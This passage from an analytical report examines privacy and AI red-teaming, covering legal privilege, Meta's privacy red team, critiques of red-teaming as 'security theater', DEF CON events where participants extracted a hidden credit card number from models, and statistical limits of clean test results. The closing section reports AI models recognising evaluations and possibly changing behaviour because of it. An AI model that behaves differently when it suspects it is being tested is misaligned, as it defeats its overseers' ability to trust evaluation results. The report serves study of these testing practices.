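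Privilege also covers only communications, not the underlying facts, so the other side's lawyers can still question employees about what the system does, even if the employees learned it only from a privileged report. Eichen and colleagues add that opponents are particularly likely to look for evidence of a known flaw when they believe a company ran tests and cannot show that it acted properly on the results. This gives leaders a legal reason to commit to repairs beforehand, as Balebako demands. For most exercises, a company would do better to write the findings down plainly, repair the faults and keep proof of the repairs. It can reserve privilege for questions that need a lawyer's opinion.

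## What a red-team exercise can and cannot show

Once the clinics have repaired the resent reminder, they know they have closed one route to a patient's appointment, but not how many others are still open. Even a successful attack covers only the routes the testers tried. If the attack fails, the company learns even less, only that these testers did not find a way in with the skills and the number of evenings they had.

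### Getting more from one route

On The Shifting Privacy Left Podcast, Balebako says a red team gives a company an "incredibly realistic" understanding of a chain of events. The chain is realistic because the testers carried it out, but the limits on the testers are less realistic. A violent former partner has no agreed scope and doesn't have to give up after ten evenings, so if the testers fail, the company may learn little about what a persistent adversary could do.

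Balebako's evidence that red-team exercises are worth running is her own experience. In her 2024 article, she writes that over five years she has seen them uncover subtle bugs and weaknesses, but she doesn't count the findings or compare them with what cheaper tests would have found. Her advice to do other work before red-teaming has some support from outside Google and Meta. Cat Coode, a Canadian privacy consultant quoted in IT World Canada's *Meta makes the case for creating a privacy red team*, liked the idea of a privacy red team. But she said that even well-known retailers, banks and hospitals lacked the staff for ordinary privacy assessments, and she would start by training designers and developers.

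When a red team finds one route to an attack, the company can choose repairs that also protect against routes nobody tried. Schwartz (2022), in *Meta Takes Offensive Posture With Privacy Red Team*, reports that once Scott Tenaglia's team at Meta reaches data it shouldn't see, it tries to get as much more as it can. This tests the rate limits, which cap how much data anyone can fetch in a given time. A good cap limits the damage however the attacker got in. Similarly, the clinics could leave the address and time out of their text messages. That would protect a patient whose former partner has the phone, even if the partner found another way to trigger a text.

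### What has become standard since 2023

Balebako said that the field had no standards, by which she meant that organisations with privacy red teams had not worked together to define and document the work. In 2022 Tenaglia complained that privacy had no equivalent of ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attackers' techniques, so Meta had written its own, with four profiles of adversaries. MITRE's 2024 model of privacy threats fills part of that gap, but guidance is still limited in some areas. Jansen, Ulmann and colleagues (2026), in *Putting Privacy to the Test*, write that researchers struggle to anonymise their data, partly because they lack clear, practical guidance. They propose an exercise in which one team tries to identify the people in a data set while another tries to prevent it.

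AI testers have had trouble agreeing on what counts as a flaw. The organisers of the 2024 DEF CON red-teaming event had no standard definition, according to the Georgetown University think tank CSET (2024), so they decided to count behaviour that significantly violated the model card, a document describing how the model and its safeguards should behave. This is much like Balebako's promise check and has the same weakness, since a developer who promises little will have few flaws under this definition.

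Some disagreements would remain under any standard. Tenaglia says that whether his team has a finding depends on local law, what the company has told its users, and what those users expect. A product can comply with the law and match the company's statements and still shock its users.

### Testing her reply about the fines

In her reply about the fined companies, Balebako claims that the fines forced them to improve their privacy work and that this improvement made red teams worthwhile.

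The dates fit the first claim only loosely. In 2019 the US consumer regulator, the FTC, ordered Facebook to review every new or modified product for privacy before launch and to report on those reviews quarterly. Tenaglia publicly described the company's red team three years later. Balebako would expect this sequence, but it doesn't prove that the FTC's order led to the team. Google began planning its team in 2012, IT World Canada reports, six years before the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect. Fines under that law cannot have prompted the plan, although earlier pressure from regulators could have.

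A researcher could test the claim by matching fined companies with similar ones that weren't fined, then recording when each improved its privacy work and when it first ran a red-team exercise. If the companies without fines did both just as soon, the fines probably weren't the reason.

A large company could run an experiment on its own products to test whether red teams are worthwhile. It might take forty products, pick twenty at random for red-team exercises, and spend the same money on cheaper tests of the other twenty. A year later, testers who didn't know which products had been red-teamed would attack all forty. The company would compare how often the testers reached personal data and how long the staff took to notice. Companies with less mature privacy work would have to run the same trial to show whether maturity makes the difference. Counting publicly reported leaks would be a poor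 substitute, because a company that gets better at noticing leaks will report more of them.

Tenaglia might object to part of this design because he considers time to detection, a common measure for security red teams, irrelevant in privacy. He admits he doesn't know what the ideal measures would be. But the 23andMe case, in which months of break-ins set off no alert, suggests he is wrong about detection.

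### The charge of "security theater"

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six exercises that organisations had described publicly on models such as GPT-4, Bing Chat and early versions of Claude, and surveyed 104 research papers. The models are old now, but the study is still a useful record of how loosely people used the term "red-teaming" while governments were beginning to rely on it.

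The exercises had little in common. Some looked for a specific danger, such as a risk to national security, while others looked for anything "harmful". Two lasted six or seven months before the model's release, whereas crowdsourced testers spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task. Testers short of time tended to return to the harms that were easiest to produce, so harder ones may have gone untested. The organisations published examples of harmful behaviour in only three of the six cases, and they never published the full cost.

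All six exercises found problems, yet none led to a decision to withhold the model. That may have been reasonable if the developers fixed the problems, but Feffer and colleagues often couldn't tell whether they had, because the developers gave few details.

Feffer and colleagues conclude that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without making them safer. They still see some value in the practice, since each exercise revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They also accept that companies may do effective work in private.

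Balebako's advice answers much of the criticism. Feffer and colleagues list questions for planning an exercise, including which threat it examines, whether the testers' resources match the adversary's, and who will fix the problems it finds. A team that had prepared as she recommends could answer all three. She also tells many organisations that they don't need a red team, so she isn't presenting red-teaming as a cure-all.

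Her choice of target also makes success easier to judge. Feffer and colleagues separated risks that people agree on, such as a leak of private information, from those they dispute, such as hate speech, and found that 69 of the 104 papers covered only the disputed kind. A tester who finds an invented patient's appointment has clearly succeeded. Privacy cases are not always so clear, though, as Balebako's example of the undeleted photo shows.

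Balebako offers less guidance on public disclosure and on when to stop a release. Feffer and colleagues want organisations to disclose significant risks that they knowingly left untested, and they ask, before the exercise starts, how much risk is acceptable. The report Balebako describes is for the organisation's leaders, and outside consultants would sign a confidentiality agreement. A company could therefore follow all her advice and still give its customers no evidence beyond its own assurances.

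Feffer and colleagues also warn that internal testers may never recommend blocking a release, because of conflicting interests, while outsiders who might recommend it often lack the power to make it happen. Balebako wants leaders to commit to repairing faults, but that doesn't commit them to holding a release until the repairs are done. The clinics could address this by adding a rule to their plan that if the testers learn where the patient will be, the assistant sends no more texts until someone has repaired the fault and tested the repair.

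### Audits and other checks

Researchers from the institute Data & Society watched the 2023 DEF CON event, where more than 2,200 people attempted 21 challenges on eight language models. In one challenge, participants extracted a hidden credit card number more than a thousand times, which everyone could agree was a failure of the models. But because the organisers had fixed the challenges in advance, the event could not uncover kinds of failure that nobody had foreseen.

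Friedler, Singh and colleagues argue in their 2023 policy brief, *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, that red-teaming suits well-defined flaws like this one and works poorly for contested ideas such as fairness. They say it cannot serve as a seal of approval, because it assesses a system only on the tests people ran. They want companies to combine it with impact assessments, external audits and public consultation. Like Balebako, they want the staff and money for repairs in place before the exercise, but they put far more weight than she does on giving outsiders access and publishing the results.

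These other checks would cover questions that the clinics' testers never face. In an impact assessment, the clinics would ask which patients the assistant could make worse off, and whether it should send texts at all. In a consultation, patients might say they would rather phone. An outside auditor could check that the clinics had made the fixes they promised.

Illinois will require large frontier AI developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. A company should not offer a red-team report in place of such an audit. Feffer and colleagues cite an earlier warning that people may share less about possible weaknesses if they see a red team as an audit.

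### A thousand clean attempts

Suppose, in an example invented for this report, that testers send a chatbot 1,000 requests and it handles every one safely. Suppose also that the requests are independent and representative of how people will use the chatbot. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n requests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound, the highest failure rate that is still plausible given the result. This bound is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

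If 1,000 attempts produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the chatbot's failure rate is 0.3%. A chatbot with that failure rate would still get through the whole test without a failure about one time in twenty, and it would fail about 30,000 times over 10 million uses. The true rate may be much lower, even zero, but the test can't establish that. To lower the bound to ten failures in 10 million uses, the testers would need about three million attempts without a failure.

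Testers would also need to make the right kind of attempts. A language model's answers vary randomly, so CSET says testers should try each prompt several times, and participants at the 2024 event had to show that their prompts were statistically likely to produce bad answers. But sending one prompt 1,000 times only gives a bound on how often that prompt produces bad answers.

The assumptions behind the calculation fail when an attacker changes tactics after each answer. The attempts are not independent, because each one builds on what the last revealed, and they don't represent ordinary use, because the attacker is looking for the rare request that works. Once attackers find it, they can repeat it or post it online, and a failure that was one in a million among ordinary requests may then happen almost every time someone sends that request.

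A test with a thousand ordinary patients would not reveal the clinic's fault, because the assistant would be right to resend the reminder to each of them. This is the best argument for Balebako's insistence on a specific adversary, but it also means that nobody can calculate a failure rate from her kind of exercise.

The same caution applies to high scores. Judges at the 2023 event accepted about half of the submissions as successful, but participants chose what to attempt and what to submit, so this does not mean the models failed in half of all conversations.

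### Models that recognise a test

All these tests assume that the system behaves the same way whether or not someone is testing it. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the research, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控* (2026).

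That figure alone doesn't make the test results worthless, because a model can consider whether it is being tested and then behave as it would have anyway. Their value depends on how much the suspicion changes the model's behaviour. The forum writer cheema (2026) discusses a measure closer to this in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, Anthropic's scoring linked Mythos 5.2's awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. But cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

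Red teams already face this problem with people. The clinics' incident response staff don't know about the exercise, because they would watch more closely if they did. The assistant now has to be kept from recognizing the exercise too, which makes Balebako's advice to use invented people harder to follow. An invented patient with an obviously false name and no history may protect real patients but also reveal to the model that it is being tested.

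The clinics could run the same attack on two invented patients, one called "Test Patient 7" and the other with an ordinary name and two years of appointments. If the assistant refuses more often for Test Patient 7, those refusals are poor evidence of how it would treat a real patient. If it treats both alike, the result is mildly reassuring, but it may have detected that both were tests.
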